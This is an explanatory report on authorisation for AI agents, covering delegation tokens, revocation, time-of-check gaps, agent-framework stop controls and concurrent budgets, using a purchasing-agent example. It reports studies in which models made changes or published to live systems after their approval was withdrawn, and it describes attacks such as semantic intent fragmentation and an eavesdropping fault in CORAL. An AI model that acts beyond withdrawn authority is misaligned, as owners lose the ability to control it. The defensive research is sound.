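| What the search agent presents | What the supplier can know | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's password or key | Whose account it is | Whether an agent is involved |
| A token in the search agent's own name | Which agent is calling | Who started the task |
| An impersonation token | The employee's identity | Whether an agent is involved |
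| A delegation token | The employee, the search agent and, as history, the purchasing agent | The purpose of the task, unless the scope expresses it |
| A token that holders can only narrow | The original grant and every added restriction | The employee's identity, if the issuer left it out |
| A separate token under the MCP rules | The search agent, and the employee if the issuer included the name | Otherwise, everyone before the search agent |

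Even a delegation token can be hard to interpret. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing systems use the `sub` field for people, service accounts and agents, and that the original definition of `act` covers only tokens obtained by exchange. McGuinness proposes recording each actor's type and which organisation's naming system its identifier belongs to. In the proposal's example, Alice asks an agent to book a trip through a tool run by another company. Both companies' authorisation servers issue tokens in the process, and the `sub` field identifies Alice in each one.

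### Inheritance and intersection

Let U be the employee's rights on the supplier account, P the purchasing agent's rights, and N the rights that the search task needs:

- U = {read, pay}
- P = {read, pay}
- N = {read}

Under full inheritance, the search agent receives all of the purchasing agent's rights, P = {read, pay}, so it can pay even though the task does not require it. Under intersection, it receives only the rights in all three sets, U ∩ P ∩ N = {read}.

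Only N narrows the permissions here, because the employee and the purchasing agent have the same rights and U ∩ P is still {read, pay}. Somebody therefore has to specify what the task needs. The purchasing agent's model could do so each time, but Yan and colleagues found that models asked to write such policies both omitted necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones. An administrator could instead set a fixed maximum for the search agent, which is less precise but could not be changed by an injected email.

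Intersection also limits the agent that serves several departments. Suppose its own rights are A = {read, contracts}. If it acts only in its own name, it can open supplier contracts for the employee. If the supplier allows only U ∩ P ∩ A, the result is {read}, because the employee has no access to contracts.

Intersection can also be too strict. Suppose the supplier lets only registered programs run bulk searches. The search agent has that right but the employee does not, so the intersection excludes it and the task may fail. The company must then decide whether the agent may use some of its own rights while working for the employee, which partly reintroduces the confused deputy problem.

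Intersecting permissions at each step of a longer chain can remove rights but never add any. Spending limits combine similarly, so a 5,000-dollar card limit and a 500-dollar instruction leave the purchasing agent with a limit of 500 dollars. But this does not divide the budget among agents further down the chain. If the purchasing agent passes its limit to two buying agents, each can spend 500 dollars, and the total can reach 1,000.

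### Authorisation propagation

Tallam uses the term "authorization propagation" for the problem of keeping access limits intact while agents retrieve data, delegate tasks and combine results. Tallam argues that this problem would remain even if no agent could be tricked by what it reads. The problem has three parts: deciding what authority passes along a chain, deciding who may see a combined result, and dealing with permissions that change during the work.

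The first part is difficult because a request between agents rarely specifies any permissions. "Find the cheapest label printer" does not specify whether the search agent should use the purchasing agent's authority, its own, or some part of either. In the supplier example, the search agent would have {read, pay} under the first reading, {read, contracts} under the second and {read} under the third. Tallam wants each agent's authority to be bounded, auditable and revocable, and never to grow along the chain. The first user's permission should be necessary for each later access, but not sufficient.

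In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. A coordinating agent splits the request into three searches: financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. The retrieval agent can access the deal room, which holds most of the documents, but not the committee's restricted workspace. Another agent then combines the results. Even if the system correctly withholds the memo, the analyst may receive a summary that looks complete but omits a major liability. To avoid this, the system has to pass on the refusal along with the results.

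### Permitted sources, forbidden combination

Someone can be allowed to read several sources without being allowed to know what they reveal together. Suppose the employee may read the equipment register, which shows who has which laptop, and a schedule of laptops due for return, which lists only serial numbers. The employee asks the purchasing agent whose laptops will come back next month. The agent matches the serial numbers and returns a list of people whom the company is about to dismiss. Company policy allows only the personnel department to know this, even though the employee may read both sources.

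In this case, the employee could have matched the register and the schedule by hand, so the company had already given them the information, although the agent makes the discovery faster and could make it by accident. But if one agent can read the register, another can read the schedule, and the employee can read neither, the combined answer gives the employee information that their own permissions would not have provided.

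Tallam notes that the problem is old and familiar to people who handle statistical databases and classified documents. Agents make it harder because they may discover sources while working, the user may never learn which sources contributed to an answer, and nobody can specify in advance exactly how a model will combine them.

The evidence that Tallam cites for real harm is mixed. An attack called semantic intent fragmentation, which splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together break a policy, succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. Tallam treats this as direct evidence of the combination problem. But only one of the attack's four mechanisms combines identifying details, so 71% is not the rate for that problem alone. A more relevant study, by Li, showed that agents with web search could link anonymised interviews to particular people through searches that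 each looked harmless.

Tallam suggests recording which sources contributed to each result and defining which combinations are forbidden, but does not claim a general solution. Writing rules for combinations by hand soon becomes impractical. With 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and most organisations would not know which are sensitive.

### Are the established access models insufficient?

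Tallam argues that three common access control models cannot handle authorisation propagation. Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as buyer, and assigns people to them. Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Relationship-based access control stores links, such as "Sam belongs to this team", and derives permissions from them.

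A useful test of each model is whether it can express the rule that the search agent may read the catalogue only while working for this employee on this order. Roles do this badly, because a company with 200 employees, 10 agents and 50 open orders might need 200 × 10 × 50 = 100,000 roles to cover every combination, and would have to keep changing them. Tallam's criticism is convincing here.

Attribute-based access control can limit a whole delegation chain because the chain's history can itself be an attribute. Tallam suggests it cannot, since it judges each access separately, but a rule could refuse the return schedule to any task that has already read the equipment register. Although the rule is easy to write, enforcing it requires a trusted component to record what each task has read and every agent in the chain to pass on the task's identity correctly.

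Relationships can also express the rule. The company could store the link "the search agent acts for this employee on order 17" and delete it when the order is complete. Tallam objects that most relationship systems do not treat agents as principals, but this is a criticism of how people have set those systems up, and Tallam accepts that the model has the right building blocks. None of the three models can recognise a harmful combination that nobody has listed, but the newer designs Tallam surveys do not solve that in general either. The claim is therefore stronger as a criticism of typical deployments than of the models themselves.

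Tallam also reports three faults from a business AI platform in live use:

- When a gateway could not connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently fell back to a wider set of permissions.
- A workspace reported that a user had entered successfully when the step that limited their access had failed.
- Containers for agents could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software inside them.

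None of these cases involved an attacker, which supports the view that authority can widen during ordinary operation. The cases are weaker evidence that access control needs a new model. The engineers fixed the first two by making the system refuse access when a step failed, and the third by building the containers from verified images. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system do not prove the theory.

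### Token scope in agent protocols

Several protocols let agents send work to one another directly. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three: Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A), the Linux Foundation's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), and CORAL, which uses a blockchain for payments. One of its 14 criteria was whether tokens could be limited to narrow permissions.

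| Protocol | Rating on token scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Vulnerable | One token can cover unrelated functions |
| CORAL | Partly protected | Fine-grained roles exist, but their enforcement was in doubt |
| ACP | Protected | Each token covers a particular operation |

These ratings come from published descriptions, not from tests of the tokens. Louck and colleagues ran attacks on CORAL's official server and on an ACP system they had built, but they did not test A2A. The good rating for ACP also assumes that a deployment turns on strict signature checks, which are optional.

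In the clearest test result, an attacking program made up the name of an agent that was not in a CORAL session and asked to receive the session's messages. The server accepted the request in all 50 trials. The fault is therefore reproducible, but it is still a single fault in one version of the software. The fault also limits the value of CORAL's fine-grained roles, because an outsider could read the messages without holding any role.

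### Where the OpenID Foundation's proposals stand

In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, South concluded that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. They work less well across organisations, or when an agent serves several people with different permissions. South also warned that agents could create further agents without any clear way to reduce the authority passed to each.

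Some of the paper's concerns have led to changes. South criticised the open registration of MCP clients because it created many anonymous ones. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules deprecate that method and recommend that each client identify itself with a web address where the authorisation server can read a description of it. South also favoured central control in companies. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a security team decide which servers employees can connect to, instead of having each employee approve them one by one. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

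Work on delegation has moved more slowly. Several proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises OAuth. A draft expires after six months unless it is renewed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the user's approval should name the specific agent, which would then have to prove its identity before receiving a token. That draft expired on 26 February 2026. The April version of McGuinness's proposal was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

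Newer drafts address some of the same problems. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to handle delegation over several steps. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to reduce an agent's authority and adds no new token fields. Kumar's draft expires on 3 March 2027. Neither draft is a standard, and publication does not mean that the Task Force supports them.

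The MCP maintainers also treat narrower authority for sub-agents as unfinished work. In August, Model Context Protocol (2026) described its current authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser", which does not suit an agent whose user is absent. Their November roadmap assigns agent identity and delegation to a working group that was still forming. The group will also finish a method that requires a client to prove it holds a secret key tied to its token, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. The maintainers have moved the protocol's next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and do not promise that it will include the delegation work.

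## What happens when a permission changes while an agent is working?

Suppose the supplier has run out of label printers on Monday. The employee approves the 430-dollar order anyway, and the purchasing agent queues it until the supplier has more. On Wednesday the finance department cuts the employee's spending limit from 500 dollars to 300. On Thursday new stock arrives, and the agent buys the printer on Monday's approval, even though the order now exceeds the employee's limit. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, calls this "Workflow Authorization Drift".

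The failure occurs between checking a condition and acting on it, an interval called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* covers software that checks a resource before using it, when the resource can change in between and invalidate the result of the check.

In ordinary programs, the gap between a check and the action that relies on it often lasts a fraction of a second. An agent takes longer because its model must reason between reading a web page and clicking on it, and much longer if the task waits for stock, another agent or a person's approval. If a spending limit has a 1% chance of changing each day, the chance that it changes while an order waits ten days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

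Either the resource or the permission can change while an agent is working. *Mind the Gap* studies changes to the resource, where somebody modifies a file or a service's reply after the agent validates it but before the agent uses it. Its benchmark has 66 user tasks, and automated detection was at most 25% accurate. In the printer case, the permission changed. The shop, price and product stayed the same, so only rechecking the employee's limit on Thursday would have stopped the order.

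### Checking at the start, at each access or before delivery

Tallam compares three times at which a system could check permissions during a long task.

| Time of the check | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Starting a task without permission | The system misses every later change |
| At each access | Using data or a service after permission has ended | The task may stop halfway and leave work to reverse |
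| Before delivery | Giving the result to somebody who may no longer see it | The system may have done all the work for nothing |

Checking permissions just before delivering a result works better for reports than for purchases. If an analyst loses access to a set of documents while an agent is summarising them, the system can still withhold the summary. But the purchasing agent has already paid for the printer by the time it reports back to the employee, so a check at that point is too late to prevent the purchase.

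Tallam leaves the organisation to weigh these drawbacks and choose, but favours checking at each access for agents that work at machine speed. An organisation can also combine the three options. For example, the purchasing agent could check the limit on Monday to avoid pointless work, and again on Thursday before paying.

### How many calls can follow a revocation?

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. An access token issued under that permission can keep working until the token itself expires, because many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without contacting the server that issued it.

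Let v be the number of calls an agent makes per second and T the token's lifetime in seconds. If the company revokes the permission just after issuing a token, up to v × T calls can follow. An agent that makes five calls a second with a 300-second token could make up to 5 × 300 = 1,500 calls. If the company revokes the permission at a random moment in the token's lifetime, the average is half that, or 750.

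The company could instead issue a credential that lasts for n calls, then check the agent's permission again before issuing a new one. If the agent has used k calls when its permission is revoked, it can still make n − k more. If n is 10, the agent can make at most 10 calls after a revocation, however fast it works.

At five calls a second, however, 10 calls take two seconds, so a token with a two-second lifetime would also allow 10. The two methods differ when the agent's speed changes. At 50 calls a second, the two-second token allows 100 calls, while the counted credential still allows 10. An agent that makes one call an hour could keep using the counted credential for about ten hours after a revocation, whereas a 300-second token would have expired before its second call. A credential with both limits allows at most n or v × T calls, whichever is smaller.

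In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) argues for counted credentials by comparing tokens to the copies of data in processor caches. Each token is a copy of a permission as it stood at some earlier time, and a revocation has to reach every copy. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated four ways of getting revocations to those copies in three scenarios, measuring time in abstract steps called ticks. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations after a revocation.

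| Scenario | Notify every agent | Wait for expiry | Check at intervals | Check after n calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast sales agent | 500 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Ten agents in a bank | 14.9 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| Five agents, one anomaly | 108 | 2,950.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

The 120-fold improvement that Parakhin reports comes from the first row and depends entirely on the chosen settings. The sales agent performs 100 operations per tick, so it performs 6,000 during the token's 60-tick lifetime, which is 120 times the 50 that the counted credential allows. A counted credential of 500 operations would have reduced the ratio to 12. The counted credential is also checked far more often than the token, since the agent uses up 50 operations in half a tick.

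In the bank scenario, agents act less often and the token expires 20 ticks after the revocation, so the counted credential does slightly worse than waiting for expiry. In the third scenario, Parakhin reports a 184-fold improvement, but the token lasts 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the token never expires. Checking at intervals works better than counting in that scenario.

The limit of n operations does not depend on these settings, but it holds only if the server that renews credentials has an up-to-date record of revocations. It also applies to each credential separately, so 20 agents with 10 calls each could make 200 calls. If an agent is hostile, the service would have to keep the count, because the agent could ignore its own. Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the allowance. The purchasing agent, for example, could charge 5,000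 dollars in a single operation.

Tallam cites the 120-fold figure as evidence that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong" for autonomous agents. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, that a token's lifetime should account for the agent's speed and that a limit on calls is safer when that speed is unpredictable.

### Checking and acting in one operation

Even a check immediately before a payment leaves a small gap, because the limit could fall after the payment tool has read it and before the shop records the order. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes closing this gap by making the final check part of the operation that makes the change. A database can do this with a transaction, which treats several steps as one. An approval is then withdrawn either before the whole operation, which fails, or after the change has been made.

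For the printer, the check would require five things:

- An approval for this exact order is still in force.
- The facts it relied on, such as the price and the employee's limit, have not changed.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- The shop, item, amount and address match what the employee approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or the agent's right to carry it out.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the employee approves the printer at 430 dollars, the price rises to 460, and the employee approves the new price, then withdraws that second approval. Only the approval for 430 dollars is still in force. A system that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval at the current price would find one of each and place an order that no current approval covers. Santos-Grueiro built such cases to test the rule and did not find them in real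 products.

Different organisations, such as a company that holds the approval and a shop that holds the resource, cannot easily share a transaction. The company can instead issue a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one exact order. The shop uses up the reservation as it records the sale. If the company withdraws the approval, the reservation may remain valid, but only for that order and until it expires.

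Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 repaired flaws from security advisories: 13 in OpenClaw and two each in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, the product relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the owner approved it, and carried out a queued action after the owner had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it had not displayed. Rechecking whether an approval is current would not fix those 12, because the system also has to compare the action with what the person approved. Both failures occur in real products, but the sample is too small and too dominated by OpenClaw to show how often.

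### When nobody withdraws anything

An agent's authority may need to shrink even if nobody has revoked a permission or edited a policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose owners tested it under ordinary market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, those tests no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though the agent and its credentials have not changed. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's limits, require a person's approval or allow it only to make recommendations. The system can restore the agent's authority if new evidence supports it, but never beyond a ceiling set by the owner.

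The system gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and attaches it to every action authorised in that state. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the final check rejects it because its epoch is out of date, and the agent has to seek authorisation again. The same method would have stopped Thursday's printer order.

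Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker, and does not claim that it prevents harmful behaviour generally. The approach also relies on people to declare in advance which evidence supports which authority. If nobody records that the trading limit depends on calm markets, a disruption will not reduce the limit.

### Do agents notice the change?

An agent that knew its approval had ended might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records on local services. The instructions allowed the agent to change a record only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change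 when the service did not check whether the change was still allowed.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

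The first column overstates the models' carelessness, since in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the permission change. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary reading tools could have revealed it, but every model still made unauthorised changes in more than half of those it answered. A status tool helped mainly when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the permission change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12.

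A notice worked much better, but it has to arrive before the model requests the change. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the change together with the preparatory step, so no notice could reach it first. An approval can always end after the agent last checks it, so the service still needs to check it too, even if the model acts on every notice it receives.

Measures of task success can hide cases where an agent acts after its approval has ended. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three customer-service tasks from the public benchmark τ-bench. When the approval ended just before the first change, four of the models still made the change in every unprotected run. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

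In another test, agents fixed bugs and published the code, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system without telling them. When the service checked only that the code was consistent, the GPT and two Claude models published to the live system without permission in all 12 runs. When the service also checked permission, it blocked them every time. The agents then published to a separately approved test system in 11 of the 12 runs, as their instructions suggested, and stopped in the other. An agent's work can therefore still be useful after a last-moment refusal if someone has authorised an alternative.

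### Stop buttons that leave work running

An owner who sees an agent going wrong will probably try to stop it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls for approval, cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a model, so any failure came from the framework.

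| Control | What an owner might expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The task's actions wait for the decision | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, another action in the same step went ahead |
| Resuming after approval | The framework does not repeat finished work | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action |
| Cancellation | No action takes effect afterwards | In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool still completed its action |
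| Timeout | No action takes effect after the deadline | In four frameworks, the action still took effect |

Suppose the purchasing agent requests a payment that needs approval and, in the same step, emails the supplier to confirm the order. The framework holds the payment while the employee decides, but the email goes out. If the employee refuses, the supplier already has the confirmation.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did. The outcome depends on how the framework schedules work, so a faster answer from the employee would not change it. Khan acknowledges that the expectation comes from the controls' names and documentation, not from a formal promise, and that some of the behaviour may be deliberate.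 A developer may well want harmless actions to continue during a pause.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with another call in 14% of runs on ten tasks written to make this possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. When Khan connected models to real frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On the more natural τ-bench tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the weakness had no effect.

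Cancellation often fails because the framework can stop waiting for a tool even when it cannot stop the tool itself. In Python, the same tool may stop cleanly if it runs in the framework's main loop but carry on if it runs on a separate thread, and the owner sees the same cancel button in both cases.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists four requirements for a complete stop. No new tool or model request starts, pending approval requests close, helper agents stop, and the model receives an accurate account of what happened. If the framework reports a closed approval request as a refusal, the model may wrongly conclude that the employee rejected the printer. The first three requirements passed their tests, although one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs for no known reason, and the fourth was still unresolved.

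Stopping work at another organisation is harder still. *Airlock* (2026) reports that the Agent-to-Agent protocol lets a client ask for a task to be cancelled, but with the caveat that "success is not guaranteed". Even if the other agent acknowledges the request, the work may not have stopped.

### Revoking a tree of agents and queued jobs

When an employee cancels a printer order, the purchasing agent may already have handed work to a search agent, reserved stock and left a message in the supplier's queue. Even if the company ends the purchasing agent's process and revokes its token, the supplier may still turn the reservation into an order.

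*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines such work as stopped when the withdrawn authority can no longer cause a new protected action and the system has a record of every relevant action that a service accepted before it began refusing them. The paper calls this state quiescence. Its procedure has six steps.

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the employee's grant. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services involved and of messages already sent under that grant. Nobody can now use it to issue or delegate further authority.
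2. The system identifies the tasks, tokens, reservations and queued messages that rely on the retired grant.
3. Each service installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action under that grant. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the fence was in place.
4. The services match every message sent between them with one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired. Without this step, two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling from one to the other.
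5. Each service signs a statement that covers its fence, its receipts, its messages and any work still open.
6. A verifier combines the statements. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" if some work is still live, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success.

The revocation does not take effect immediately. After its first step, a queued order can still go through if it reaches the supplier before the supplier's fence is in place, and the company then learns this from the receipt.

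The second step matters when agents share work. If the search agent is also comparing prices for the finance department, shutting down everything below the purchasing agent would interrupt finance's work too. Zhu and Wang allow a job to continue if another current grant is enough on its own, but the system must formally move the job to that grant without changing the operation. A job that needed both grants has to stop.

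The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the verifier never declares quiescence while the retired grant can still cause a new protected action. The assumptions are demanding. The list of services must be complete, every protected action must pass through a service that enforces its fence, and each service must keep accurate records. If one supplier offers no way to block an old request or find out what happened to it, the result may stay indeterminate permanently.

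The tests used 17 prepared cases on a local ledger with dummy actions, and all 17 ended as expected. In the most informative comparison, a worker had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. A cancellation request alone did not stop the action in either of two cases. Retiring the grant without a fence did not stop it either. When the grant was retired with a fence in place, the service rejected the action in both cases.

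A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to contain errors. These tests support the logic of the procedure, but they involved no outside providers. Cancellation requests in the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol do not currently include the fences and receipts that the procedure needs, so suppliers would have to add them.

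### Effects that no revocation can undo

Revoking a permission affects only future actions. It cannot recall an email that the supplier has read or reverse a payment that the card issuer has completed. Zhu and Wang treat a refund as a separate task with its own authorisation. A company that cuts off all of the purchasing agent's access to the supplier may therefore also prevent it from cancelling the order, so the company should decide beforehand who will cancel it instead.

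Information is harder to take back than money. Parakhin points out that an agent which has read 50 records still has their contents in its working text after it loses access to the database. It may also have passed them on. People could also use the record of contributing sources that Tallam recommends to find and review everything derived from data the agent should not have had. *Airlock* reports that none of the built-in controls it examined identifies which other agents have used a faulty output.

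### What frequent checking costs

If a permission check takes 50 milliseconds, checking before each of 1,000 catalogue requests adds 50 seconds, while checking after every 10 adds 5 seconds. Parakhin gives the average delay added to each call as the time for one check divided by n, the number of calls between checks. Doubling n halves the delay but doubles the number of calls an agent can make after a revocation.

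For actions with lasting effects, the delay from checking permissions is usually short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Khan's external gate, which holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation, added about one millisecond to each change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, obtaining a reservation from one service and using it at another took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. The proposed method took less than one millisecond longer than a simpler checker doing the same job.

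Refusing legitimate work can be a bigger problem. A very short reservation may expire before the agent can use it. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost no 100-millisecond reservations led to a completed action. Checks can also be too sensitive. When Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the whole record, changing a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. Tying the printer's approval to its price and delivery address, but not to the wording of the product page, would avoid this, although somebody has to choose the right facts.

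A system that must confirm every permission depends on the service that holds them. If that service is unreachable, the system can refuse the action and delay legitimate work, or rely on an earlier answer that may be out of date. The choice can differ within one task. The search agent could keep reading public catalogue pages for another minute, while the purchasing agent waits to confirm the employee's limit before it pays.

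## How can components running at once agree on what is allowed?

Permissions can fail even when nobody changes them, because several components may use the same permission at once or hold differing copies of it. Suppose the employee sets a single budget of 500 dollars for a label printer and a scanner. The purchasing agent starts two buying agents, one for each item, and a small program called the ledger records how much money is left. Each buying agent finds a suitable product for 400 dollars.

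| Step | Printer agent | Scanner agent | Ledger shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the balance, 500 | | 500 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance, 500 | 500 |
| 3 | Checks that 400 ≤ 500 | | 500 |
| 4 | | Checks that 400 ≤ 500 | 500 |
| 5 | Pays 400, records 500 − 400 | | 100 |
| 6 | | Pays 400, records 500 − 400 | 100 |

The agents have spent 800 dollars, although both checked the budget first and both checks passed. The ledger shows 100 dollars left because the scanner agent calculated the new balance from the old one and overwrote the printer agent's entry. If the printer agent had finished before the scanner agent read the balance, the scanner agent's check would have failed, so an ordinary test that runs one agent after the other would not reveal the fault.

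### Reserving money before spending it

A survey from November 2026 describes the same failure with a limit of one item instead of a sum of money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that each agent's credential stays valid whatever the other agents have done. A token for purchases of up to 500 dollars does not change when another agent spends 400 dollars of that limit. The agents therefore need a shared record of the amount left.

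The table shows that a shared record is not enough. The ledger must also check the balance and reserve the money in one atomic step, so that no other request can come between the two. Let *L* be the limit, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved for payments in progress. The ledger grants a request for *a* dollars only if *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*, and it adds *a* to *R* in the same step.

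The printer agent's request succeeds, because 0 + 0 + 400 is less than 500. The scanner agent's request then fails, because 0 + 400 + 400 is 800. When the printer agent has paid, the ledger moves its 400 dollars from R to S. If the shop rejects the order, the ledger subtracts the 400 dollars from R, and the scanner agent can try again. The total can never exceed L, as long as the payment tool refuses any charge that has no reservation or exceeds the reserved amount.

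### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Suppose the printer agent sends a payment request and gets no answer. The shop may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card and lost the connection before replying. If the agent tries again, the company may pay twice. The reservation does not prevent this, because both attempts can use it.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended action that stays the same each time a program attempts it. The framework creates a key for the printer order before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The shop stores the key with the result of the order. If the same key arrives again, the shop returns the stored result without charging the card again. If the framework generated a new key for each attempt, the shop would treat a retry as a separate order.

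Conventional programs usually retry by sending the same request. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, such as choosing another shop, splitting the order in two or switching to a different payment tool. No shop can then recognise the second attempt as a repeat. The ledger can still block the duplicate if too little of the budget remains. While it holds the first 400 dollars of a 500-dollar budget in reserve, an order for the same printer at another shop will fail, but with a budget of 5,000 dollars that order would succeed.

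The ledger must therefore not release a reservation just because time has passed. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the outcome as unknown until the shop confirms or denies the charge. How soon that happens depends on the shop. A service may be able to cancel a pending request, detect duplicates or report whether a request was completed, but many offer only some of these functions. If a shop detects duplicates, a retry is safe, but the shop may not report whether the first attempt succeeded.

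Their article reports no experiments of its own. It proposes test environments that inject timeouts, simultaneous requests and permission changes, because a normal run may contain none of them. Bounded Agents, one of the designs they survey, keeps budgets and a history of each session, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, a condition the two buying agents violated.

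### The new enemy problem

Agreement is harder when permission records exist in many copies. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that controls access to Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other Google services. The system stores more than two trillion access control lists and copies them to data centres around the world. Most checks can therefore use a nearby copy, but a change takes time to reach every copy.

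This delay can cause what they call the "new enemy" problem. They give two examples. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they take on the folder's permissions. If a check does not account for the order of these two changes, Bob can read the new documents. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a single document and Charlie then adds text to it. If a check uses an old copy of the access list, Bob can read the new text even though he lost access before Charlie wrote it.

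Agents can easily produce the same sequence. The employee might remove the search agent from a folder of contracts and then ask the purchasing agent to save a supplier's confidential offer there. The search agent could read the offer if its next request were checked against a copy of the folder's access list that still included the agent.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie.

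1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar answers this question from its latest data.
2. The reply contains a zookie, which encodes the time of that check. The service stores the zookie together with the text.
3. When Bob tries to read the document, the service sends the zookie with its question. Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie.

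The underlying database always gives a change a later time than the changes that led to it, so the time in the zookie is later than the time of Bob's removal. Any copy recent enough for the new text therefore includes his removal.

If nobody edits the document after Bob's removal, its token, the zookie, is older than the removal, and Bob may be able to read the old text for a little longer. That is often tolerable, since he could have read it before. A payment is more like Charlie's edit, which Zanzibar checks against the latest data. The design is also available outside Google, for instance in the authorisation software OpenFGA, whose guide *What is Google Zanzibar?* cites the 2019 paper as its source.

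### Two records of one right

Two separate records of the same right may never agree, unlike copies that lag behind, which eventually catch up. ClawHub, the online catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, had such a fault until September 2026. According to CVE-2026-100604, which stack.watch reproduces, a skill that belonged to an organisation also kept the user ID of the person who had first published it. When someone asked to transfer, delete or restore the skill, ClawHub checked that old ID before checking the requester's current role in the organisation.

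A publisher whom the organisation had demoted or removed could therefore still take over the skill, along with its trusted name and history. The organisation had updated its own records correctly, but nothing was going to update the other record, so waiting would not have helped. The developers deployed a fix to the public site on 11 September. They confirmed the flaw in one version of the code but did not establish how long it had existed.

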